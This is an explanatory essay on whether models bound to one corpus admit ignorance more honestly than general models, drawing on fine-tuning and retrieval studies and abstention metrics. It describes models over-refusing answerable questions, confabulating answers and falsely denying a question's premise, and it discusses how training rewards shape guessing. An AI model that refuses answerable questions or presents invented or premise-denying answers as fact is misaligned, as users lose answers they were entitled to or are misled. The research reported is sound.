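# Do models bound to one corpus know their limits better than general models?

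## Bounded models and honesty about what they do not know

A language model is a program that writes by predicting what comes next, one small piece of text at a time. The best-known ones are general models, which learned from a broad sweep of the web and which people ask about any subject. A narrow model is tied to a single bounded corpus, either by training on it or by looking things up in it. A bounded corpus is a fixed body of text whose contents someone could list, such as one person's letters, one wiki as it stood on a certain date, or the English books of one period. A historian can ask a narrow model what people might have foreseen in 1913, and a company can use one to answer questions from its own manuals.

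Users will eventually ask a narrow model about something its corpus does not contain. The model can respond that it lacks the answer, or it can make one up. Narrow models might do better here than general ones, since their limits are so plain to their builders, but they might also do worse. The comparison is hard, partly because there are several quite different ways to tie a model to a corpus, and most of them produce a system that is still built on a general model.

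### Where answers come from

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to turn input into a prediction. During training, the program predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights to make the real token slightly more likely. A model that has to complete "Oasis played their first gig at the" does better if its weights somehow carry the name of the club, so over billions of tokens the weights come to hold a great many facts that nobody entered individually. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can reproduce from its weights without a text in front of it. The training procedure doesn't mark where knowledge is missing. The model computes a probability for every possible next token whatever the question, so it can always produce a fluent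 continuation.

A model can also store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it in its original passage, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis first played but fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk. A list of what a corpus contains shows what a model had the chance to learn, so it overstates what the model can recall.

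### Three ways to tie a model to one corpus

The most thorough way to bind a model to one corpus is to train it from scratch, starting with random weights and using only that corpus. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call models trained only on historical text "vintage". Their model has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, according to its model page (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). They also trained a twin with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, for comparisons with modern models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did something similar with 54 billion tokens and a 1913 cutoff.

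In principle, a model trained on one corpus is limited to what that corpus contains. In practice, outside text gets into the corpus, and knowledge from it shows up in the model's answers. This is called leakage. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. For the first version, Liu dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. Given the list of Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, that model continued with the first character of the next reign name, though that reign began in 1851. Liu rebuilt the corpus and then searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four whole books still appeared to be too late, and one medical classic included 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

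Fine-tuning starts instead from an existing model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can change all the model's weights. A less demanding method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes them and trains a small add-on. Where the original model multiplies by a grid of weights *W*, the adapted one multiplies by *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the two thin grids *B* and *A*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the add-on holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Removing the add-on restores the original model exactly.

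How much the adapted model forgets while the add-on is in place is less clear. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small model called BERT learned several tasks in a row. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), which used the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B, forgetting was about equal under the two methods. With either one, the model lost roughly half of the answers it used to get right on medical exam questions. These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Qwen experiment compared the methods at equal amounts of new learning. In the BERT experiment, LoRA presumably led to less new learning, since overall accuracy was lower than with full fine-tuning (59.5% against 64.5%) even though the model forgot less. On the three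 other tests in the Qwen experiment, the model also kept about four fifths or more of its old correct answers. A general model fine-tuned on Victorian novels has still been trained on text about television, so Liu does not consider a fine-tuned modern model to have any real cutoff.

Retrieval grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search program compares the question with passages from the corpus, by shared keywords or by the closeness of numerical summaries of their meaning. It adds the best few passages to the prompt, often with an instruction to answer from them. The passages help most when the weights hold little of the relevant knowledge. In *NanoKnow* (2026), smaller models gained more than larger ones from a passage that contained the answer. But *Co-LMLM* (2026) says most such methods add context "while leaving parametric knowledge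 largely intact".

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, ran a test in which one can see this happen. An 8-billion-weight Llama model got 83.7% of its answers right from memory, on a set of 37 different questions about well-known things. Fasolino then gave it true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from those. It declined in all 147 runs. The knowledge had gone nowhere; the model was following an instruction not to use it. (This is one small model, and a larger or less obedient one might peek.)

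Some researchers try to keep facts out of a model's weights, but this is unusual. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text, one of which answered 3.9% of a set of factual questions from memory, compared with 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart. A typical fine-tuned or retrieval-grounded model can draw on both the corpus and whatever the general model had already learned, and users often cannot tell which one an answer came from.

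### Four kinds of question

A general model can answer from a single corpus. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests abstention with one such corpus, the wiki of the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025.

Some questions are answered in the corpus, such as what a skeleton horse drops when a player kills it (bones). Others are on the corpus's subject but fall into a gap. Copper horse armor got its wiki page only in July 2025, so the older wiki doesn't list its armor points, although it has plenty on leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Other questions have nothing to do with the wiki, but the general model can answer them from its weights, such as which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for. Neither the wiki nor the general model can answer some questions, such as what Kaepernick's sister had for breakfast.

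All of these except the one about the skeleton horse are out-of-corpus questions, meaning the corpus neither states nor implies the answer. A model trained from scratch on only the wiki would have no more chance of answering the Kaepernick question than the one about breakfast, because it isn't built on a general model.

The Kaepernick question is the awkward one for the retrieval-grounded model, because it is unclear what an honest reply would be. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) argue in *Honesty and Its Limits* that the standard for honesty depends on the role in which someone speaks. They discuss a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it, and a climate scientist who speaks on behalf of her scientific community. On their account, the teacher's disbelief does not make the lesson dishonest, because her pupils rely on her, as a teacher, to tell them what the evidence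 supports.

By the same reasoning, a model that speaks for the wiki can honestly say that the wiki has nothing on Kaepernick, but it would mislead people if it presented its own recollection as the wiki's content. A model that speaks for itself should name the San Francisco 49ers, because "I don't know" would be false. Fasolino's model named the team when it had no passages to read, and replied "Not enough information" when it had unhelpful ones. Whether a tester should mark the second reply as a success or a failure depends on whom the model was supposed to speak for.

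Whether models may use their own knowledge greatly affects the results. In a side experiment, Thakur and colleagues told six models to answer only from one retrieved passage. The models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When they could also use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable ones. Refusing an answerable question was often correct under the stricter instruction, because the search had found the right passage for fewer than half of those questions.

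### What a model can reply

Thakur and colleagues print several real replies to the question about copper horse armor, whose correct answer is 4 points. Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer and listed the kinds of horse armor they did mention. This is an abstention, a reply stating that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, answered 8, which is a confabulation, or invented answer given as fact. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item in the game and would therefore provide 0 points.

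The Qwen reply is a premise denial, meaning that it asserts copper horse armor does not exist when the model has no way to know this. Players who have the armor learn nothing true from the reply, and those who have only heard of it are left with a false belief. A tester might still accept the reply as a kind of refusal, because a premise denial can look like caution.

The measured abstention rate depends heavily on how testers classify replies that deny a question's premise. Without retrieval, the models that Thakur and colleagues tested abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions on average, and premise denials made up another 32.4% of the replies. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes replies that refute the query as a form of abstention. A tester who read that broadly enough to cover premise denials would report that the same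 models abstain about half the time.

A confabulation is also not a lie, at least in the usual sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test built to separate honesty from accuracy, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants the listener to accept it. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that honesty applies at all to something people treat as a mere tool, which can only be reliable or unreliable. The measures below only count replies, so they can be used without settling that dispute.

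### Measuring it

To measure whether a model knows its limits, researchers must first decide which questions are unanswerable. SQuAD 2.0, an early test of this kind, counted a question as unanswerable if the accompanying passage lacked the answer. When there is no passage, researchers often use the model's own errors instead. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sort questions into known and unknown by whether the model answered them correctly before it was trained to abstain. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, object to judging by performance. They searched the public training data of the model Pythia and called a question answerable if some document there contained the answer. By that standard, 94.7% of the questions that an earlier method had classed as unanswerable, because the model did not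 get them right every time, were answerable. A bounded corpus makes this sort of check much easier, which is one good reason to study narrow models.

In an invented example, a tester has 100 questions. The answers to 60 are in the corpus. The other 40 are outside it, and neither of the two models being tested can get them right, so any attempt at those gives a wrong answer. Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 54 right. Model B answers 54 of the 60 inside questions, 50 of them correctly, and attempts 18 of the 40 outside ones. It declines the remaining 28.

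| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 46 | 22 |
| Coverage | 100% | 72% |
| Error rate among answers | 46% | 31% |
| Correct abstention rate | 0% | 55% |
| Inside questions declined | 0% | 10% |

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. The error rate among answers excludes abstentions, so for Model B it is 22 mistakes in 72 answers. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions to which the model responds that it lacks the answer, here 22 of 40. Premise denials do not count as correct abstentions.

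Over-refusal means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. Testers seldom know which questions those are, so they usually count every answerable question the model declined, which somewhat overstates over-refusal. Model B declined 6 of 60 answerable questions. If it has the same knowledge as Model A, it would have got 54 right by answering all 60, so four of its six refusals were over-refusals. It would have answered the other two questions incorrectly.

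Papers sometimes use similar names for different measures. Wen and colleagues' formula for "abstention recall" also includes wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, on the reasoning that the model should have declined those too. This gives Model B 50% instead of 55%. Their "abstention rate" is the share of all questions that the model declines, which is 28% for Model B. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same term for the share declined among questions that call for abstention, which is 55% for Model B.

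A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right. Calibration is useful, but it alone doesn't determine when a model should stop answering. If Model A attached "54% sure" to each of its 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but nobody could use its confidence to separate the inside questions from the outside ones.

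Model A gives more right answers and Model B gives fewer wrong ones, so which is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes this explicit with a number *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t*, and an abstention scores zero. A model that has probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *t* if it answers, so it should answer only if *p* is larger than *t*.

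Over the 100 questions, Model A scores 54 − 100*t* and Model B scores 50 − 72*t*. The scores are equal at *t* = 1/7, where the penalty for a wrong answer is a sixth of the reward for a right one. Model A scores higher when the penalty is smaller than that, and Model B when it is larger. Above *t* ≈ 0.69, where the penalty is about 2.3 times the reward, both scores are negative, so a model that refused every question would do better than either.

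An and Xu warn that measuring only truthfulness or only helpfulness is misleading, because more truthfulness tends to come with less helpfulness, so they combine the two in a harmonic mean. If the inside questions count as known and the outside questions as unknown, their formula gives Model A zero because it never abstains. The machine that refuses everything also gets zero, although the two are unlikely to be equally useful to anyone.

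The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. If Model A's behaviour on each kind of question stayed the same but the test had 90 inside questions and 10 outside, its error rate would drop from 46% to 19%. The correct abstention rate does not change with the mix in this way, so it is safer to compare across tests, provided that over-refusal is reported with it.

Real models, like these invented ones, can rank differently on abstention and accuracy. When Thakur and colleagues gave their models retrieved passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning had the highest correct abstention rate of all 40 set-ups, 87.7%, but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Qwen3.5 27B, also without extended reasoning, had the highest accuracy on the answerable questions, but its correct abstention rate was 36.0%.

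### Three expectations

One view is that a closed corpus has clear limits, so a narrow model can recognise when a question falls outside them and admit it more readily than a general model would. Others expect a model trained on a narrow corpus to learn the confident manner of its texts and to keep answering that way on questions the texts don't cover. A third view is that breadth hardly matters, because models abstain when training and scoring reward them for it, and guess when, as Terven and colleagues point out, a mistake is penalised no more than "I don't know".

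## The view that a closed corpus makes ignorance easier to admit

NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers questions about documents the user uploads, is built on this expectation. In *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote that tying the model to the user's sources "does seem to reduce the risk" of invented answers, though they advised users to check the answers. Google makes a firmer claim in its *Frequently asked questions*: "If the answer isn't in the source material, it won't provide a response."

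Google gives no measurement for either statement. *Do better research with NotebookLM* (Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, 2026) announced a large upgrade and reported how often the new version beat the old one in side-by-side comparisons. That win rate doesn't measure how often either version admits that it lacks an answer. Martin and Johnson also wrote that the model can access only the documents a user picks. This can be true of the text in its prompt, but not of the information already in its weights.

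Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wants to strip most of the knowledge out of a model and keep a "cognitive core", perhaps with as few as a billion weights. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that training on the web gives a model both knowledge and the unrelated ability to reason, and that the knowledge probably holds back the reasoning. The smaller model might have to look up facts, but Karpathy said "it knows that it doesn't know". This is a forecast about models 20 years from now, and nobody has yet built one to test it on.

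Most people who like this idea are drawn to it mainly for reasons other than honesty. Karpathy's chief complaint is that models rely on their memory and do badly on anything unlike the web. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, which proposed a "pure-reasoner" model shortly before Karpathy's phrase caught on, objects to how many weights are used to store facts. Goedecke asks whether a tiny model could look facts up with tools, and notes how hard it is to run a strong model on one's own computer. None of these proposals requires a closed corpus, because the small model could look things up on the open web. The view is strongest for a system that limits both what the model reads, as Google does, and what it remembers, as Karpathy would.

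### Why it might work

A bounded corpus has a finite number of passages, so anyone who doubts the claim "the corpus does not contain this" can search it. No one can check the claim "nobody knows this" in the same way, because that would mean searching everything people know. A general model's training text is finite too, but its developers usually don't publish it, and even if they did, the model might fail to recall what it was trained on.

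The second argument concerns what the model has to go on when it replies. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago, and text in the prompt to working memory. With the old Minecraft wiki's passage on horse armor in the prompt, the model can check the list and find that copper is missing. Its weights may offer no comparable sign of a gap. When Kusuma and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Pythia gave to its own answers, they found almost the same spread for questions that its training data covered as for questions that it didn't. (Pythia is an old model with 12 billion weights, and newer ones may do better.)

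Third, a model with fewer stored facts has less material for a plausible guess. A general model trained on a lot of text about Minecraft can produce a believable number of armor points for an item that wasn't in its training data. A model trained on no text about the game would have to look the item up or pick a number at random.

This is the weakest of the three arguments, because having nothing to guess from makes a model's guesses worse but doesn't stop it from guessing. The model must also have learned to look things up or decline when it has no good answer, and Karpathy's description assumes that it has. Karpathy also concedes that a useful model needs some basic knowledge, because it can't look up everything and still think, so the model would still have something to guess from.

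### An assistant for one group's papers

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from a research consortium's collection of about 68,500 papers, mostly on chemistry, biophysics and membrane biology. The model can search the collection, read whole papers and search again, using up to 30 tool calls, rather than just receiving a few passages. The component that reads a paper must either quote the sentence that supports its answer or return "not found". The main model then decides whether to answer or decline.

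Fischer and colleagues ran the software with three models: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba, and gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI. In one test, they asked about 100 papers that do not exist. For 80, they made up a DOI, the identifying code of a published paper, and checked that the official registry had no such code. They described the other 20 by an invented title and claim. The models could also search the web. Qwen3.6 refused correctly 98 times and Qwen3.8 all 100.

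The score of 72 for gpt-oss-20b is a lower bound because the scoring program, which looked for refusal phrases, could not classify 24 of the replies. In 20 of those, the model ran its searches and then stopped without writing anything. The researchers read the other four and found no invented citations. If all 24 counted as refusals, the model would score 96, though a blank reply gives the user no information.

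Few tests would suit the first argument better, because a single lookup can settle whether a DOI exists. The scoring was also lenient, since any reply containing a refusal phrase passed. Thirteen of Qwen3.8's 100 refusals also cited a real paper from the collection, and the researchers read only four of these replies to check whether the model offered the paper as related reading or as the answer.

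A second test, by Fischer and colleagues, used real papers. They asked a model 50 biology questions, each of which depended on a single paper, twice with web access switched off. The model searched the full collection the first time and a copy without the 49 source papers the second time. The model, software and questions stayed the same, so any difference should come from the missing papers.

With the papers removed, the models declined 80–92% of the questions. The results are more telling for questions that a model had answered correctly with the paper. Qwen3.6 declined 28 of its 32 and got three wrong, Qwen3.8 declined 24 of 27 and got one wrong, and gpt-oss-20b declined 16 of 20 and got none wrong. However, the models had also declined 30–42% of the questions with the papers available, so part of their good record comes from declining often in general.

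### How much the software contributed

Fischer and colleagues credit the software more than the models, and their comparison of the two Qwen models in different set-ups supports this. The comparison uses 199 multiple-choice questions whose source papers are all in the collection, so a perfect system would never decline to answer.

| Model and set-up | Right answers | Declined | Errors among answers |
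|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, from memory | 34% | 23% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6, given five abstracts | 13% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6, full software, no web | 70% | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8, from memory | 39% | 4% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8, given five abstracts | 21% | 50% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8, full software, no web | 66% | 28% | 8% |

The five abstracts did lead both models to decline far more often than they did without them. But the models wrongly treated information missing from the abstracts as missing from the whole corpus. The answers were in the collection, usually in the body of a paper. When the models did answer, they were hardly more reliable than when they answered from memory. Errors became rare only when the software let them read the full papers.

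The clearest evidence comes from a software upgrade that added explicit detection of missing papers. Fischer and colleagues report that correct abstention on the removed-paper test rose from 20% to 67% with the upgrade, although the corpus was equally closed before and after. Other changes in the upgrade may have helped, and there are no results for the bare models on the nonexistent papers, so it is unclear how much of the 98–100% is due to the software.

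### A test built from a model's own training data

Kusuma and colleagues used a closed but broad corpus, the roughly 207 billion tokens of varied text that the general model Pythia was trained on.

The researchers began with trivia questions whose answers they already had, and treated each one as unanswerable until they found a training document that answered it. First, a language model picked out the names in the question. A keyword search then fetched documents containing both those names and an accepted answer, and a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether any of the first 100 was enough to answer the question. If none was and more documents remained, the researchers discarded the question, which happened less than 1% of the time.

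If no document from the keyword search answered the question, they tried a search by meaning, which can find passages with different wording. Llama judged the ten closest passages, and a question counted as unanswerable only if none of them answered it either. Student annotators agreed with Llama's judgments 83% of the time and with each other 90% of the time, so some labels are presumably wrong. The final test had 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones.

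Their method for answering, called RETAIN, searches the same training data. It fetches ten passages, and a fine-tuned copy of Pythia judges whether each one contains enough to answer the question. If none does, the program replies "I don't know". Otherwise a second fine-tuned copy answers with the help of the first suitable passage.

Kusuma and colleagues scored each method by the harmonic mean of the share of its answers that were right and the share of answerable questions it got right. RETAIN scored 58.6, while Pythia with only an instruction to admit ignorance scored 30.8. The best rival method, R-Tuning, which trains a model to say whether it is sure of its answer, scored 40.1. RETAIN also declined to answer 87.6% of the questions in HoneSet, a separate set of 930 that even people cannot answer.

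The two shares can be turned back into approximate counts, which are easier to interpret:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 4,400 | 6,860 | 10 |
| RETAIN | 5,850 | 3,470 | 1,950 |

RETAIN gave about half as many wrong answers and more right ones. But only 594 questions were unanswerable, so it refused at least 1,350 questions that were answerable from the training data. Pythia would probably have got many of these wrong, so not all of them were over-refusals.

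Retrieval accounts for only part of the gain. When Pythia received passages without a separate judge of their relevance, it scored 40.0. Adding the judge raised this to 46.6, and fine-tuning the answering model as well raised it to 58.6. Without the judge, the fine-tuned model scored 19.7, well below Pythia with no passages. It had been trained only on passages that contained the answer, so it treated every passage as if it did. In RETAIN, as in MuninAI, the closed corpus helps because a separate step checks it for the answer.

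### Missing from the corpus or from the world

One objection is that a corpus leaves out many true things, so someone who hears that a search found nothing may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find. Fischer and colleagues' software guards against one form of this mistake. When a user searches only part of the collection, it also shows how many results the whole collection would give.

A failed search does not necessarily show that the corpus lacks the answer. With web access off, Qwen3.8 declined 55 of the 199 questions whose source papers were in the collection. It answered 41 of those correctly once it could search the web. MuninAI therefore records separately whether it read a paper and found no answer, could not read the file, could not tell which paper the user meant, or could not obtain the paper. Only the first counts as evidence about what the paper contains. According to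 Google, NotebookLM may likewise fail to answer because the sources lack the information, the question was too vague for the search to find the right passage, or a source set off a safety filter.

Defenders of the view can reply that a model that reports only what its corpus contains can answer without making claims about the world. "The wiki doesn't list copper horse armor" is an honest answer whether or not the item exists. Unless the search was thorough, though, the model should still answer "I found nothing in these papers" rather than "these papers contain nothing".

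That kind of honesty may not be much use to a player who wants to know how strong the armor is. Google has since loosened the limits on its own product. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat announced in June 2026 that NotebookLM could search the web for new sources, though users would still control which ones they added. The following month, Woodward (2026) announced the product's new name in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. Google still tells users in *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* that chat responses "only use data from your sources", but it also describes newer chat features that can search the web and work "with or without sources". With those features on, the model can respond to a gap in the user's documents by searching further instead of declining to answer.

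## The view that training on a narrow corpus teaches confident guessing

Few corpora contain a list of what they leave out. A diary may record where its author dined on a thousand evenings without listing the evenings it skips. Someone who turns the diary into questions and answers for fine-tuning will naturally write questions that the diary can answer, so every example ends in an answer. On this view, a model trained on these examples learns to give answers like those in the diary, and keeps doing so when the diary doesn't contain the answer.

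Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trace the idea partly to a 2023 lecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the answer in each example, whether or not the model knows it, so the model may also learn to answer when it doesn't know. Kusuma and colleagues' fine-tuned copy of Pythia behaved much like this, treating every passage as if it held the answer.

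### Why "I don't know" becomes less likely

Suppose a model is asked where the diarist spent Easter, and it gives "I don't know" a probability of 50%, Porto 30% and Lisbon 20%. The answer in the training example is Lisbon. A standard training step raises Lisbon's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability (0.8), and lowers the score of each other reply in proportion to that reply's probability (0.3 for Porto and 0.5 for "I don't know"). Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so with a step size of 1 the new probabilities are about 46% for Lisbon, 23% for Porto and 31% for "I don't know".

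The next example may have Porto as its answer, and then Porto gains back what it lost. "I don't know" is never the given answer, so it loses a little every time. The same weights handle other questions that begin with "where", so the loss can carry over to questions outside the training set. (Real models work token by token and take much smaller steps, but the direction is the same.)

The training answers determine what the model says instead of "I don't know". Suppose the diary yields 300 "where" questions, and the answer to 120 of them is Lisbon, more than for any other place. At first the model can't link each question to its place, but it can still learn what kind of answer such questions get. If it has to use the same probabilities for every question, it does best by choosing each reply's probability *q* to minimize the sum of −*n* log *q* over all replies, where *n* is the number of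 times the reply occurs. The solution is *q* = *n*/300, so Lisbon gets 40% and "I don't know", which never occurs, gets 0%.

With more training, the model may memorise the 300 answers, but it falls back on the general pattern when a question is new. If someone asks where the diarist's sister married, which the diary never mentions, the model names Lisbon about 40% of the time. If the program always picks the most likely reply, as many tests do, it names Lisbon every time. The 40% might be a fair estimate of the chance that another of the diarist's own dinners was in Lisbon, but it is irrelevant to a sister who lived in Brazil, and the user sees only the word "Lisbon".

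### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this fallback an intelligent "blind guess" and tested whether models make it. In their account, the guess depends only on unfamiliar training examples, which the original model lacks the knowledge to answer. The model can already connect a familiar question to its answer, so it relies less on the guess. If the model had known 100 of the 300 diary answers beforehand, and 90 of those were Lisbon, only 30 of the other 200 would be Lisbon, and the model would guess Lisbon 15% of the time.

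Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on exam questions with four options, A to D. In the first model's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were also spread evenly, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, and the second moved towards giving B and C a probability of one half each.

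They then did the same with trivia questions and "I don't know". To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the original model and counted the wrong ones. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply instead. They trained a third model with the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, and its replies did not vary with how familiar the question was. The refusals in the training data therefore have to be attached to questions that the model cannot answer.

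Relabelling unfamiliar examples with refusals is awkward for a narrow model. If the corpus is a private diary, the unfamiliar examples are the facts the model is supposed to learn, so relabelling them would teach it to decline questions about the diary. The builder would need to teach refusals with a separate set of questions that the diary doesn't answer.

Kang and colleagues found that rewards had a similar effect when they trained models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own replies. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. When abstaining also scored −3, a guess could never score lower than abstaining, and the models guessed at unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, a guess scored higher on average only if its chance of being right was above 60%, and the models increasingly abstained.

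In longer texts, a model's guess reads like a typical example of the genre. After ordinary fine-tuning on plot summaries, one model described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as the story of a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. On average, 45% of the claims in this model's summaries were true. It wrote about less familiar titles in about as much detail as familiar ones, but got more of the details wrong.

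### New facts and old ones

Training a model on a narrow corpus may cause it to give wrong answers to questions it could answer before, as well as to those it never could. Few builders of narrow models would mind some damage to general knowledge if the model learned the corpus well. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues began the controlled study of this damage in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using Google's PaLM 2-M.

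They first sorted facts by how well the model already knew them, asking it each question several times with different example questions and answers in the prompt. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model's most likely answer is right every time, and MaybeKnown if it is right only some of the time. It is WeaklyKnown if the most likely answer is never right but the model sometimes gives the right one when it can choose less likely answers. If the model never gives the right answer, the fact is Unknown.

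When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, it learned the unknown ones much more slowly. As it learned them, its errors on other questions rose roughly in proportion to the number learned. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked early, when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, so stopping training at that point avoids most of the loss in accuracy.

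Early stopping preserves a model's old facts by leaving most of the new ones unlearned. That makes it a good remedy for teaching a format, such as short answers, but a poor one for teaching the contents of a diary.

These results concern only accuracy, though. A model can lose old facts without losing its ability to decline, or the reverse, so refusals have to be counted separately.

### Refusals lost after a few examples

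Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) counted refusals in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions and sometimes declined to answer with phrases like "I couldn't find any information". They wrote 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, and sorted them by how often the model answered correctly, much as Gekhman and colleagues had. For example, the model always answered correctly when asked where the Alfa Romeo MiTo was assembled (Turin), but never correctly named a member of the band Ashes of Ares.

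The researchers then used LoRA to teach the model between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts, going through the examples ten times, and asked it all 21,036 questions again. The table shows the runs in which the model trained on new facts only. The last column is from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong because of common false beliefs. The model has to pick the one true option from four or five.

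| New facts | Refusals | Different answers given | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 | 48,136 | 38.2% |
| 1 | 758 | 48,084 | 35.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 22,804 | 30.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 37,394 | 30.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 49,403 | 30.4% |

The original model refused about 15% of the questions. That was already far too few, because it never answered 14,373 of them (68%) correctly. Training it on one new fact removed three quarters of the refusals, and training it on ten removed them all. After the ten-fact run, the model's grasp had improved on only 2.1% of the questions, so most of the lost refusals presumably became wrong answers.

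Training on ten facts also halved the range of the model's answers. Its most common answer became Alençon, a town in Normandy, which it gave 9,393 times, whereas the original model's most common answer came up 661 times. This only partly matches the Lisbon case. Among the facts that the model went from always getting right to never getting right, 29% now received one of its overused answers, but only 4% received an answer from the ten training examples, so the overused answers mostly did not come from the training set. After training on 500 facts, over a fifth received a training answer, which is closer to what the Lisbon case predicts.

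The variety of answers recovered with more training facts, but the refusals did not. TruthfulQA scores stayed low too, at 29.0% after 500 facts and 29.4% after 3,000. (That test gives the model no chance to decline, so it says little about abstention.)

Training may remove refusals even without new facts. In one run, Pletenev and colleagues trained the model on one new fact and ten it already knew well, and refusals also fell to zero. In a run with one new fact and one known fact, 816 remained. If unfamiliar facts were the main cause, ten familiar ones should have made little difference. The results fit better with the arithmetic of the Easter example, in which any answered question makes "I don't know" less likely. But no run used known facts alone, and the refusal counts come from one model, so this evidence is only suggestive.

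### How far the damage spreads

Some corpora contain more that is new to a model than others. A book on the history of chemistry covers people and places that appear often in the model's earlier training data, whereas almost every answer in a private diary is new. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that this difference matters a good deal. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a subject of study. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of them to control which facts the model had learned.

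The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers. The baseline version used only known people. For each of four other versions, they replaced one kind of fact, such as the university, with facts about people absent from the model's earlier training. They tested every version on a separate group of known people who were not in the fine-tuning data.

Accuracy on university questions fell from 44% to 18% when the university facts were new, and accuracy on birth years fell from 55% to 25% when the birth years were new. Accuracy on the kinds of fact that stayed familiar fell by at most about three points. Accuracy on real questions from Wikipedia fell from 20% to between 14% and 18%, depending on which kind of fact was new. Larger models did no better. Qwen2.5-32B lost about 74% of its accuracy on the kind of fact that was new, though its training settings were different.

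Dang and colleagues found that, within one kind of fact, the proportion that was new mattered more than the number. As long as some known university facts stayed in the training set, the damage grew slowly until new ones dominated. When the known ones were removed, even a few new facts did severe damage. A diary or a company's internal manual is close to this case, because all of its facts may be new to the model. Training on the question-and-answer pairs as running text, instead of as separate exercises, did not prevent the damage. With ten times the data, accuracy on universities fell from 66% to 1% when those facts were new.

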